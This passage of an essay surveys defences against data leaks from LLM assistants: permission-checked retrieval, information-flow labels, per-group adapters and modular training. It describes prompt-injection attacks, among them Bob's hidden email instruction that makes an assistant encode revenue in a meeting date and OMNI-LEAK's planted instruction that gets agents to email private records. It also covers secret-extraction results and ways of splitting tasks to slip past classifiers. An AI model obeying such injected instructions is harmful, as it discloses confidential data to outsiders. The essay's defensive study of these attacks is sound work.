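Differential privacy also permits small leaks, so a system that leaks a little may still have a formal guarantee. Suppose the hospital could prove that no answer leaks more than 0.001 bits about a patient's diagnosis, and it stopped each user after 100 answers. Each user would then learn at most 0.1 bits. An attacker guessing the answer to a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand, would still be wrong nearly a third of the time, though colluding users could learn more by pooling their answers. *Breach By A Thousand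 Leaks* shows that enforcing such a limit also makes a model less useful to honest users.

Neither refusal training nor measuring the leak afterwards provides such a limit. Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates of I are lower bounds, and the amount of information a decoder extracts is likewise only a minimum for how much is there. Fairoze and colleagues recovered 44% of the four-digit secrets from Opus with a fixed set of tasks, and 82% from the same model when they chose each new task based on the digits they had already recovered.

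## Checking permissions before the model reads

A model can't leak a document that has had no effect on it. The hospital can leave Mrs Lindqvist's diagnosis out of the context whenever a receptionist is asking, instead of including it and telling the assistant not to reveal it. Ordinary software can do this, using the permissions that already control who may open her record.

### From the question to the answer

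Assistants that work with an organisation's documents usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation. With a permission check added, it has five steps:

1. Software splits the documents into passages and builds an index. For each passage it computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and searches for the passages closest to it.
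3. It discards every passage that this user may not read.
4. It puts the remaining passages into the model's context, along with the question.
5. The model writes the answer.

A system that skips the third step still appears to work. Arceo and Narsing point out in *Securing the Agent* (2026) that search ranks documents by relevance, not authorisation, so one customer of a shared system can receive another's confidential data because it matches best. If the receptionist asks why Mrs Lindqvist needs a taxi, the best match in the hospital's records is probably the neurologist's letter.

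Checking permissions after the model has written its answer is too late. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a Microsoft paper, that a filter on the output can't detect whether the model drew on information the user isn't allowed to see.

Strictly, the permission check should come before the ranking. Suppose the software picks the ten best passages from all the hospital's records and then removes those the receptionist may not read. For a patient with a thick clinical file, nine of the ten might be doctors' notes, which leaves one appointment letter. For a patient with hardly any notes, all ten might be letters. The receptionist would get a less complete answer about the sicker patient. Searching only the passages the receptionist may read avoids this.

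With the check in the right place, noninterference is easy to prove. Let V be everything the receptionist may read, and q the question. The software builds the context c from V and q alone, and the probability of each answer depends only on c and the model's weights. Two hospitals D and D′ that differ only in Mrs Lindqvist's diagnosis have the same V, so they produce the same context, and for every answer a

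Pr[answer = a in D] = Pr[answer = a in D′].

The receptionist may choose the next question after reading the answer. Each answer has the same probability in both hospitals, so each next question does too, and the same argument applies to the next answer. The proof doesn't require examining the model, so it holds even if the model is careless or an attacker has persuaded it to reveal everything it has read.

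The proof assumes that the permissions defining V are correct. It also assumes that the weights contain no protected data, since otherwise they could differ between D and D′, and that nothing else, such as a stored memory, carries protected data from one user's session into another's.

### A reply to somebody outside

Checking the permissions of the person who asks is enough only if nobody else will see the result. Bhatt and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to draft a reply to an email from Bob. Alice may read her whole mailbox, so checking her permissions blocks none of it. Bob's email proposes a meeting, but it also contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and suggest a date that matches the figure. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and proposes 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, which reveals the revenue to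 Bob.

They require everyone who will see the output to be cleared for every input. When the model writes Alice's reply to Bob, the context may include only documents that both of them may read. If Alice copies in Charlie, the software must check Charlie's permissions too. For a shared document, it must check the permissions of everyone who can open it. They apply the same rule to the documents used to train a model.

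If the assistant needs a document that Bob may not read, the software can ask Alice for consent. If the assistant sends emails without showing them to her, the software must leave the document out. Asking for consent protects Alice better than showing her the draft, because a draft that says "How about 7 May?" wouldn't alarm her the way the question "May Bob learn this project's revenue?" would.

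Checking permissions first leaves the assistant with less information, though Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much less. Each additional reader can only shrink the set of usable documents. If four colleagues could each read a random 60% of the files, only about 13% would be open to all four. Colleagues' permissions usually overlap more than that, but an outsider like Bob may be cleared for little except his own correspondence with Alice. The assistant then can't check Alice's calendar for a free day, which is the one thing it needs to write the reply. It also has to use a public model instead of one trained on the company's internal documents. Alice can consent to the use of her calendar, but if she gets ten such requests a day, she will probably stop reading them.

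### Labels that follow the data

The rule for Bob works when the software can identify the audience before the model reads anything. An agent often has no set audience at that point, because it may read a dozen emails and open some files before choosing whom to write to. Information-flow control lets the agent read first and restricts where the results can go.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the method in three steps. Software attaches a label to each item the agent reads, passes the labels on to anything derived from those items, and checks them before the agent acts. A confidentiality label can simply be the set of people who may read the item. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only the people in both sets may read a text based on the two:

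{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Once the agent has read both, its output is labelled {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. The label depends on what the agent has read, not on how it words the reply, so hiding a figure in a date wouldn't change the label.

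Labels can also record whether data comes from a trusted source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that uses both kinds of label. For example, an email from a stranger is untrusted, so an agent that has read it may not take a consequential step, such as making a payment, based on that email. This guards against prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions like Bob's.

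Simple versions have reached commercial products. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that since July 2026, files made by Microsoft 365 Copilot have inherited the highest sensitivity label among their sources.

### Why labels only rise

Any word a language model writes may depend on anything in its context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore concludes that, for now, one can only assume that a model's output carries every label attached to its input.

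The label on a conversation can then only become more restrictive, which researchers call label creep. An agent at the hospital might read the staff rota, which everyone may see, then a ward list that 15 people may see, and then a psychiatric note that only one doctor may see. From then on, only that doctor may see anything the agent writes, including harmless information such as the canteen's opening hours.

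Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much a better arrangement of agents can slow the spread of high-sensitivity labels. They generated random tasks of 20 linked steps, marked some steps as sensitive and divided the work among five or more agents. An agent that received sensitive material kept a high label for the rest of the task. They counted the steps that ended up with that label, as a rough measure of how much work the rules might block.

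Labels spread least when every agent could talk directly to every other, though no arrangement stopped the spread entirely. With four sensitive steps, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of high-label steps by about five percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive steps to a few specialists. But someone has to monitor the connections between agents, and a fully connected group has 10 with five agents and 190 with 20.

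An agent can also handle data without reading it. In FIDES, software puts a restricted result into a variable, and the model that plans the task sees only the variable's name. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner calls the mail tool, receives a variable name in place of the untrusted text, and calls a second, isolated model to summarise the text. That summary goes into another variable, which the planner passes to the messaging tool. The summary keeps the emails' labels, but the planner's own label doesn't change because it hasn't read any of the text.

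CaMeL, an earlier 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the two models more strictly. Its planner turns the user's request into a program and never sees the values the program produces when it runs (Girrens and Wang, 2026). Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. FIDES, by contrast, lets the planner open a variable if it has to, but doing so raises the label. Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, writes the whole plan in advance, checks every flow in it before any tool runs, and rejects the plan if any flow breaks the rules.

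### Who may lower a label

Somebody must be able to lower a label, because doctors write letters to patients and generals issue public statements. In FIDES and several related designs, that is largely the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a follow-up to FIDES. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can declare the whole email trustworthy, and the agent can then carry them out without asking about each one. Its designers deliberately left out a similar button for declaring data no longer confidential, because whether it is right to release something depends on who will receive it and why. The user therefore approves each message separately.

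These systems don't always require a check on recipients. Kolluri and colleagues' rule for sending data permits a message if all the recipients may read its contents or if the agent decided to send it before reading anything untrusted. Microsoft's sample policy for chat messages does the same. The second condition assumes that the user wanted the message sent and has the right to release its contents. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, but an organisation with ranked clearances can't rely on it. Under the "no write down" rule, a general may not copy a secret into an unclassified file, even if the general wants to. The doctor's agent could also misunderstand a request and send a diagnosis to the front desk without having read any untrusted text. The hospital should require the check on recipients every time, which FIDES can also enforce.

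A model can make the decision instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that intercepts everything an agent tries to write or share. If protected records may be involved, a separate model compares the proposed text with them and judges whether it reveals them. An attacker can't persuade the agent to skip this check, because the agent doesn't decide when it runs. But a model still makes the judgement, so the protection again depends partly on how often a model fails.

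FIDES can also release very small amounts of hidden data. The isolated model can answer a question about the data with only yes or no, and FIDES labels the answer as carrying at most one bit of information. A policy may then let the planner act on it. This works well against prompt injection, since an instruction can't fit into one bit, but a yes or no may be enough to reveal Mrs Lindqvist's diagnosis.

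Costa and colleagues prove only that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which blocks direct flows of protected data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. FIDES would therefore let an agent book Mrs Lindqvist's taxi because of her diagnosis. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter standard, noninterference, too restrictive because the agent could do almost nothing publicly visible after reading a secret. Permission-checked retrieval does meet that standard, but only because the model never reads the secret.

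### How many tasks still get done

Researchers have tested most of these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office tasks in four simulated settings, with optional prompt injections. Costa and colleagues measured how many tasks GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
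| FIDES with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, the checks halved the ordinary agent's task success rate, from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. The checks stopped every attack. Without them, Costa and colleagues counted 152 genuinely successful attacks on the ordinary agent. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made better use of the variables and widened FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks from 8 to 16 percentage points.

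Kolluri and colleagues object that this comparison overstates how well the ordinary agent does, because in practice a person has to approve its risky actions. They counted only the tasks an agent finished without asking anyone. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24% of tasks this way, FIDES 50% and Prudentia 59%. Prudentia does better because its planner has access to the labels and the rules, so it can avoid steps the rules would block.

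SPA's stricter planning caused a larger drop in task success. Turning on the label checks cut its success rate on AgentDojo from 53% to 29%, though no attack succeeded. FlowSeal, tested on other benchmarks, completed 72% of harmless tasks, against 76% for the best competing defence, and leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. A strict consent procedure written into the prompt leaked 44% to 76% of the items under three new attacks by the same researchers.

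These numbers are a poor guide to what a hospital would lose, because AgentDojo has one user at a time and rules on untrusted data caused most of the failures. Costa and colleagues hid data from the planner only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, and Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's drop to the same kind of rule. Keeping staff with different clearances apart could make many more or far fewer tasks fail. Models may also now resist the attacks too easily for the tests to show much. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which tests another label-based system against CaMeL on the Slack tasks, every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the rules switched off.

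### When the permissions are wrong

A permission check enforces permissions as they are set. Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, shows users only data they already have permission to view. But John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that those permissions are often much too broad. A team may have opened its site to all staff or created a public link, and old group memberships can go unchecked for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot.

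The mistakes are old, but they used to matter less. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, told John that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious people, and that agents don't get tired. An employee might have needed weeks to come across a misfiled redundancy plan, but an assistant that searches everything the employee is allowed to open can find it while helping with something else. Bargury says Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have it.

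The software that checks permissions can also have faults. In February 2026, according to John, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite company rules meant to prevent this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to January and the fix to February. The error affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox, though DIGIT notes that a sent email may contain the whole thread, including replies.

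The folders were the users' own, so the error didn't in itself show anyone a stranger's mail. It broke a separate rule about which text the assistant may process at all. Still, a proof about a check doesn't cover folders where the check doesn't run. A fault like this is at least easier to find and fix than an unreliable refusal. A tester can put a marked email in every folder and see which ones reach the model's context, and once the code is right, it treats every email the same way.

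### Indexes, caches and memories

The proof also assumed that information passes between users only through the permission check. Shared systems break this assumption in several places, including the index. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) note in their survey of privacy in AI agents, *Agents That Know Too Much*, that attackers can often reconstruct text from its embedding, and that search scores can reveal whether a particular document is in the collection. An index of protected documents therefore needs the same protection as the documents. Keyword search can leak information more subtly, because it usually gives more weight to rare words. If the software counts words across all the hospital's documents, a new batch of psychiatric notes can reorder the receptionist's search results from the appointment letters. The hospital can avoid this by keeping a separate index for each level of access.

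A cache stores earlier results to save time. If a doctor asks whether Mrs Lindqvist can drive home and the system reuses the answer when the receptionist asks, it skips the permission check for the receptionist. The cache should reuse answers only between users with the same permissions. Even a cache that never gives an answer to the wrong user can leak information through timing, because a faster reply can reveal that a doctor has just asked the same question.

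Lahjouji and Colaco warn that information an agent saves in one session can appear in a different user's session. SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label when the agent uses the result again. In tests with several requests in a row, the agent retrieved the stored result it needed in 90% of cases, compared with 95% without label checks. The planner sees a description of each memory but not its contents. This is safe for one user, but if the whole hospital shared the agent's memory, a description such as "Mrs Lindqvist's epilepsy medication" would also need a label.

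The conversation itself can also hold restricted information. A doctor may discuss a patient with the assistant and then add the receptionist to the chat to arrange transport. The clinical notes retrieved under the doctor's clearance are still in the context, so whenever somebody joins, the software has to check the whole context again against the new person's permissions.

### Agents that work for somebody else

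Large assistants often consist of several agents, with one that divides up the work and others that query databases or send messages. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a group with a proper permission check. The database agent could read the private employee table only when the user had the right to see it, so an attacker without that right could not get the data by asking for it.

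The attacker could, however, plant an instruction in data that everyone could read. When someone with higher clearance later asked a harmless question that involved this data, the database agent followed the instruction, fetched private records with that person's permissions, and got the messaging agent to email them out. Of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, resisted every version of the attack.

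Every read in this attack was authorised. The system checked that the user was allowed to see the private table, but it didn't check whether the recipient was. If a list of permitted readers had stayed attached to the records as they passed between agents, the messaging tool could have refused to send them to an outside address, even with all the agents under the attacker's control. This works only if the list travels outside the agents' own messages, because an agent that has been tricked could otherwise misreport it.

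### What permitted documents imply

Keeping protected documents out of the context doesn't stop the model from working out what they contain. It can still infer that someone has epilepsy from the clinic's name in the appointment book and a request for transport. Tracker attacks, which combine several totals to work out a protected value, also pass the permission check because the user is allowed to see each total.

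Lahjouji and Colaco find that information-flow control is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both secrets pieced together from several sources and inference over a series of sessions. That seems too generous when the labels are sets of readers. If the receptionist may read two documents, they are in both sets and therefore in the intersection, so the software will release any conclusion the model draws from those documents. Labels help only if somebody has marked the combination as more sensitive than its parts, as the designers of MITRE's constraint processor had to do for cargo and fuel. The hospital would have to notice that a clinic name and a transport request together reveal a diagnosis, and then decide which of the two the front desk can do without.

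## Separate weights for separate levels

A permission check keeps protected documents out of the context, but it doesn't help if the model has already learned their contents in training. Bhatt and colleagues propose an equally strict rule for training: an organisation may give a model to a user only if that user may read every private document in the model's training data. The Pentagon's plan might produce a model trained on reports from two secret programmes. Under this rule, only people cleared for both could use it.

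The proof works like the one for permission-checked retrieval. Suppose two hospitals differ only in one document that a user may not read. No model available to that user was trained on the document, so training produces any given weights with the same probability at both hospitals. At worst, the user can extract a passage from a document they could already open.

If a hospital trained one model on all its documents, hardly anyone would be allowed to use it, but a model trained only on documents open to all staff would learn little about any department's work. The hospital therefore has to choose a model's training documents and its users together.

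### A complete block in the permission table

Suppose four people have these permissions for four sets of documents:

| | Ward notes | Drug charts | Budgets | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical director | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ward manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accountant | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The rule allows any model whose users may all read all of its documents, so that users and documents form a complete block in the table. The director, the manager and the nurse form a block of six cells with the ward notes and drug charts. The director and the manager form the largest block, of eight cells, with all four sets of documents. The nurse and the accountant have no documents in common, so no block contains both, and any model they share would have to be public.

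The number of cells is a rough measure of usefulness, because it rises with the number of both users and documents. But it can mislead, since the block of eight leaves out the nurse, who may need the model more than the director does.

If an administrator names the users, software can go through the documents once and keep those that all of them may read. Finding the largest block without such a list is much harder. Four users form 15 possible groups to try, but 40 form more than a trillion, and the problem is NP-complete.

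Copilot Tuning, a Microsoft product that trains models on a company's own documents, uses a shortcut to find groups of users who may all open the same documents. It takes each document's list of readers, finds every document that all of those readers may open, and then adds any other users who may open all of those documents. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to work well in companies, where many documents often share the same few lists of readers.

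The shortcut can still miss the largest block. The table has only two lists of readers, one with the nurse and one with the accountant, and each leads to a block of six. No document has the director and the manager as its only readers, so the software never tries that pair and misses the block of eight.

Permissions also change after training. If the nurse loses access to the drug charts, the model will still contain them, and the hospital will have to stop the nurse from using it or train a new one.

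### One base model, many adapters

A separate full model for each level of access would be expensive, and according to *DOMBA*, each one might have too little training data to be useful. Adapters are cheaper because all users share one large model, and each level adds only a small set of weights.

The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a large table of weights, W. An adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so that the layer computes

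Wx + BAx.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many as W. Training changes only A and B, so everything the model learns from the new data is stored in them, and leaving out BAx restores the original model exactly.

The hospital starts with a base model trained on public data and trains one adapter for each group of documents with the same permissions. A trusted program, which is ordinary software outside the model, looks up the user's groups from the login and loads only the permitted adapters. The answer then depends on the question, the base weights and the loaded adapters. The data used to train an unloaded adapter affects none of these, so the answer satisfies noninterference. A user can't get the model to use that adapter by prompting it,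 because the adapter's weights aren't part of the calculation.

An adapter needs as much protection as the records it was trained on. In *Cheap Forgetting*, Pandey planted a hundred 16-digit numbers in the training data of an adapter for a small Llama model and could then extract 97% of them. Halving the adapter's contribution reduced this to 0%. But this was tested on only one small model, and with the adapter at half strength, the model predicted new text only about as well as the base model alone.

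### How the software chooses an adapter

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patients' payments, and the finance officer gets one based on payroll and supplies.

The test of this design used pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a separate access group with its own adapter. The model was given the first half of a page and had to predict the second. The measure of success was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect.

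| Base model | Site's adapter forbidden | All adapters allowed | Correct adapter always used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 16.1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 68.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The adapters clearly hold much of what the models learned about each site. But the first column doesn't show what the base model knows by itself, because when the right adapter was forbidden, the software loaded one for another site, which may have made the predictions worse than using no adapter. The guarantee doesn't depend on perplexity, since it comes from the program that loads the adapters.

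The software picked the correct adapter 69% to 81% of the time when all of them were allowed. It compared the question with sample documents from every group, including groups the user may not read. A change in a restricted document could therefore change which permitted adapter the software loads. This leak is probably tiny, but the answer is no longer strictly independent of protected data. *SEQR* (2025) describes a way to avoid the problem by choosing the adapter that produces the strongest response inside the model, which requires no documents from other groups.

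Huawei's *AC-LoRA*, presented in 2025, compares the question with the documents behind each adapter and combines the outputs of the best-matching adapters the user is permitted to use. On two datasets, it matched or exceeded other methods of mixing adapters. It also alerts users when they may lack access to the most relevant material, but this hint depends on protected documents. For example, a nurse who asks about plans to close each ward in turn and gets the hint only for the maternity ward has good reason to think that secret plans for that ward exist.

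Some designs don't use a trusted program. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), each group has a key that becomes a special token in the request, and a small trained network recognises the token and chooses the adapter. A trained network can make mistakes that a lookup table would not.

### Measuring the access advantage

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the design. An answer is "relevant" to a user's groups if the model produced it using only the general weights and weights trained on those groups' data. The paper proves that loading adapters according to the login always gives relevant answers, as long as users can't tamper with their credentials.

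Real software may have faults that the proof doesn't cover, so they also proposed a way to audit it. An auditor logs in as users with different permissions and measures the "access advantage", which is how much better the system handles a group's data for a user who has access to it. They measured this in two ways:

- **Utility gap index.** The auditor compares the quality of the answers with the group's own adapter and with another group's adapter, then averages the difference over pairs of groups.
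- **Domain distinguishability index.** The auditor loads one group's adapter and tries to tell that group's training records from another group's by how well the model predicts them. In the version reported here, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

With Llama 3.1 8B and one group per user, the simplest method of telling records apart scored 0.97 to 0.99 on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, PubMedQA, a set of medical articles, it scored 0.81, though a stronger method reached 1.00. The utility gap varied much more. It was about 0.5 for exact answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in ten subjects, and close to zero on PubMedQA.

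Software had sorted the PubMedQA articles into groups by similarity, but the groups were still so alike that one group's adapter answered another's questions about equally well, so the low score doesn't indicate a leak. A high score wouldn't rule one out either. If the right adapter answered every protected question and the wrong one answered a tenth of them, the utility gap would still be 0.9. The measures can show that the software loads different adapters for different users, but they can't show that a user without access learns nothing.

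High scores also depend on memorisation. On SimpleQA questions that were not in the training data, the separate adapters gave the exact answer only 2% of the time, so a gap of 0.5 can only have come from questions they already saw in training. A single adapter trained on all ten subjects answered 17% of the new questions. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the difference to how little data each separate adapter had. Separation also reduced accuracy on questions about weapons, from 60% to 49%, but made almost no difference on a larger set of news articles.

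The proof also does not cover information that the base model learned before anyone trained an adapter. Reuters published the news articles in 1996 and 1997, so the base model might have been trained on them. Jayaraman and colleagues could not find out whether it was, although its poor initial predictions suggested that it had not learned them. If a hospital's records leaked onto the web before a supplier collected its training data, the base weights may contain them, and unloading an adapter would not remove them.

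### Staff who belong to several groups

A user with access to several groups needs knowledge from all of them. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three methods: loading the permitted adapters together, merging them into one beforehand, and training a new adapter on the combined data. The table shows the utility gap for exact answers when users had access to two groups, again with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Dataset | Load both | Merge both | Train on both |
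|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions (WMDP) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| News articles (RCV1) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Training on the combined data did best in every case. Adapters trained separately interfere with one another, and performance collapsed when more than two were loaded at once. Fleshman and colleagues also found that averaging two adapters instead of using one raised Mistral's perplexity from 1.9 to 34.8. *PermDoRA* (2026) tested a more elaborate way of averaging adapters, but the method had no consistent advantage over standard merging.

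Training a separate adapter on each combination of groups' data takes much more computation as the number of groups grows. With n groups there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for ten groups and more than a million for 20. With ten groups, each group's data would go into 512 adapters, so the hospital might have to retrain all 512 to delete one patient's file. It would have to retrain only one if each adapter were trained on a single group's data.

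A hospital needs only the combinations that its staff actually have, so 3,000 employees need at most 3,000 adapters. Storing that many is feasible. According to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), typical servers already keep thousands of adapters for one base model and process requests for different ones together. But sharing a server this way gives the trusted program more ways to fail, such as matching a request to the wrong adapter in memory. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) runs a single adapter inside protected hardware and leaves isolating several owners' adapters on one base model to future work.

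Separate adapters also miss knowledge that comes only from combining different groups' documents. Suppose the pharmacy's documents say that a drug has been recalled, and the ward's notes say which patients take it. A doctor with access to both asks which patients are affected. Neither adapter has learned the connection, and *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* found that averaging adapters or choosing between them often fails to combine such facts. These methods worked better when the datasets shared a pattern of reasoning. For the recall, the hospital would do better to retrieve both documents and put them in the model's context.

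Adapters work even less well when permissions depend on individual patients. Each doctor may read only their own patients' records, and Mrs Lindqvist could change doctors next week. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. The approach suits a few large groups whose membership seldom changes, such as a legal department or a research project.

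### Experts trained apart

An adapter's small size limits how much it can learn. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds a model from much larger separable parts. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each word.

Each data owner takes a copy of the public model, freezes its weights and trains a new expert beside it on private data. Because all the owners train beside the same frozen model, their experts can work together without being trained together. Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router. To exclude an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its row.

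Shi and colleagues started from a public model with 7 billion weights and added seven experts, for subjects such as news, code and mathematics. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller experiment with four datasets, FlexOlmo, with its separately trained experts, scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

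The paper states that deleting an expert guarantees the complete removal of its data. This is true of the basic design, because no other part of the model has learned from that data. But the version that scored 52.4 also had a final round of router training on public documents that resembled each owner's private ones. Those documents were chosen partly by using the private data, so a faint trace of that data remains in the rest of the router after an expert is deleted. The version without this step allows exact removal and scored 51.3, only 1.1 points lower.

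Users who are allowed to load an expert can sometimes extract its training data. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and asked it to continue each one ten times. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a public model that had not trained on them. A publisher may accept that rate, but with 10,000 patient letters it would mean 70 letters reproduced. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

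### Modules that confine what a model learns

Zhang and colleagues, who steer a model's activations to enforce permissions, argue that restricted knowledge is too entangled with general skills to separate cleanly without damaging the model. This is a serious objection to dividing a model that has already learned everything together. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) instead separates subjects during training. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to every layer for each restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module is active and always learns from the text, while the shared weights learn from it only some of the time. The operator switches the module off for users who shouldn't have that knowledge.

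The researchers used children's stories to compare GRAM with separate models, each trained without the restricted data. A score of 0.6 means that an ordinary model would have reached the same performance 60% of the way through its training. On restricted topics, GRAM scored 0.95 with the relevant modules on, and the separate models scored 0.96. With the module for stories about deadlines off, GRAM scored 0.61 on those stories, and a model that had never read any scored 0.65. On ordinary stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and the separate models scored 0.96, so the separation reduced performance only slightly.

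GRAM also performed much like separate models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, with one training run instead of five. Removing a module reduced ability more as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the missing abilities by training on 512 sample passages, and GRAM resisted this about as well as models that had never seen the data. When only part of the restricted data had labels, GRAM removed far more of the restricted abilities than filtering did.

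But these are measurements, and the method can't offer the guarantee that an unloaded adapter does. In the tests on scientific subjects, the shared weights learned from the restricted text half the time. Even if they never did, the separation would not be exact, because the shared weights sometimes train on ordinary text while a randomly chosen module is switched on, and what that module has learned then affects them.

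The scores are also averages over many texts. A model could lose most of its ability in virology and still remember one patient's test result word for word. GRAM is therefore better suited to restricting a broad ability than to hiding a particular fact. Even removing the data completely has limits, because a model that had never read a story about a deadline could still predict one fairly well from what it had learned elsewhere.

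### When the protected thing is an ability

AI companies restrict abilities when they fear misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking skills, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's trusted-access programmes reserve some abilities for approved users.

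Restricting a whole model to approved organisations works like refusing to load an adapter. People without access can't use the model's abilities unless someone with access helps them or the weights leak. With Fable 5, the same person may use the strong model for one request and the weaker one for the next, so the safeguards have to classify each request by its purpose. If they let a dangerous request through, the model that answers it still has the dangerous ability. Roland and colleagues make this objection to refusals and classifiers in general.

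Such a judgement is difficult because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A request to find a flaw in a program could come from the program's owner or a thief. An attacker can also divide a harmful task into steps that look harmless, much as a tracker divides a forbidden query into permitted ones. Trusted access avoids some mistakes by considering who the user is, though a company can still approve the wrong person.

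Rerouting protects a skill, so a user who notices the switch to a weaker model learns nothing about a patient or a secret project. This is an advantage over Huawei's hint about inaccessible documents. But the user does learn which wording triggered the switch and can try different wording.

The failure rate then matters less than the number of attempts the company allows. Suppose a classifier has an independent 90% chance of catching each dangerous request, and an attack needs 20 answers from the strong model. The chance that all 20 requests get through on the first try is practically zero. But an attacker who can retry each step will need about ten attempts per step, or 200 in all. Suspending accounts after a few caught requests would stop most such attacks, unless the attacker can easily open new accounts.

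A removable module could control access without relying on a classifier. The company would switch on the hacking module only for approved users, and everyone else would get a model without it, whatever they asked. Roland and colleagues have shown this only for models with up to 5 billion weights, and they expect that an attacker who can retrain the model on enough data would recover part of the missing ability.

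## Limiting how far protected data can change an answer

Permission checks and separate weights keep protected data away from a user completely, so the user also loses any harmless information in it. For example, a hospital's departments may all write discharge letters in much the same way, but the letters one nurse is allowed to read could be too few for a model to learn that style. A less strict design lets the model learn from all the letters, or read protected text while it answers, but limits how much the protected data can change its answer.

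### Two models that have to agree

*DOMBA*, short for "double model balancing", trains two models on different documents and suppresses what only one of them has learned. The hospital sorts its access levels into two groups and trains one model on each group's documents. If psychiatry is in the first group and cardiology in the second, both models learn the hospital's style, but only the first learns psychiatry's confidential information.

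The pair would also suppress cardiology's secrets, even for cardiologists. To avoid this, the hospital further trains a copy of the first model on cardiology's documents, and cardiologists use that copy with the second model. Both models in their pair have then been trained on cardiology's documents, but only one has been trained on psychiatry's. The extra training can use an adapter.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the software does the following:

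1. It gets the probability of every possible next token t from both models, p₁(t) and p₂(t).
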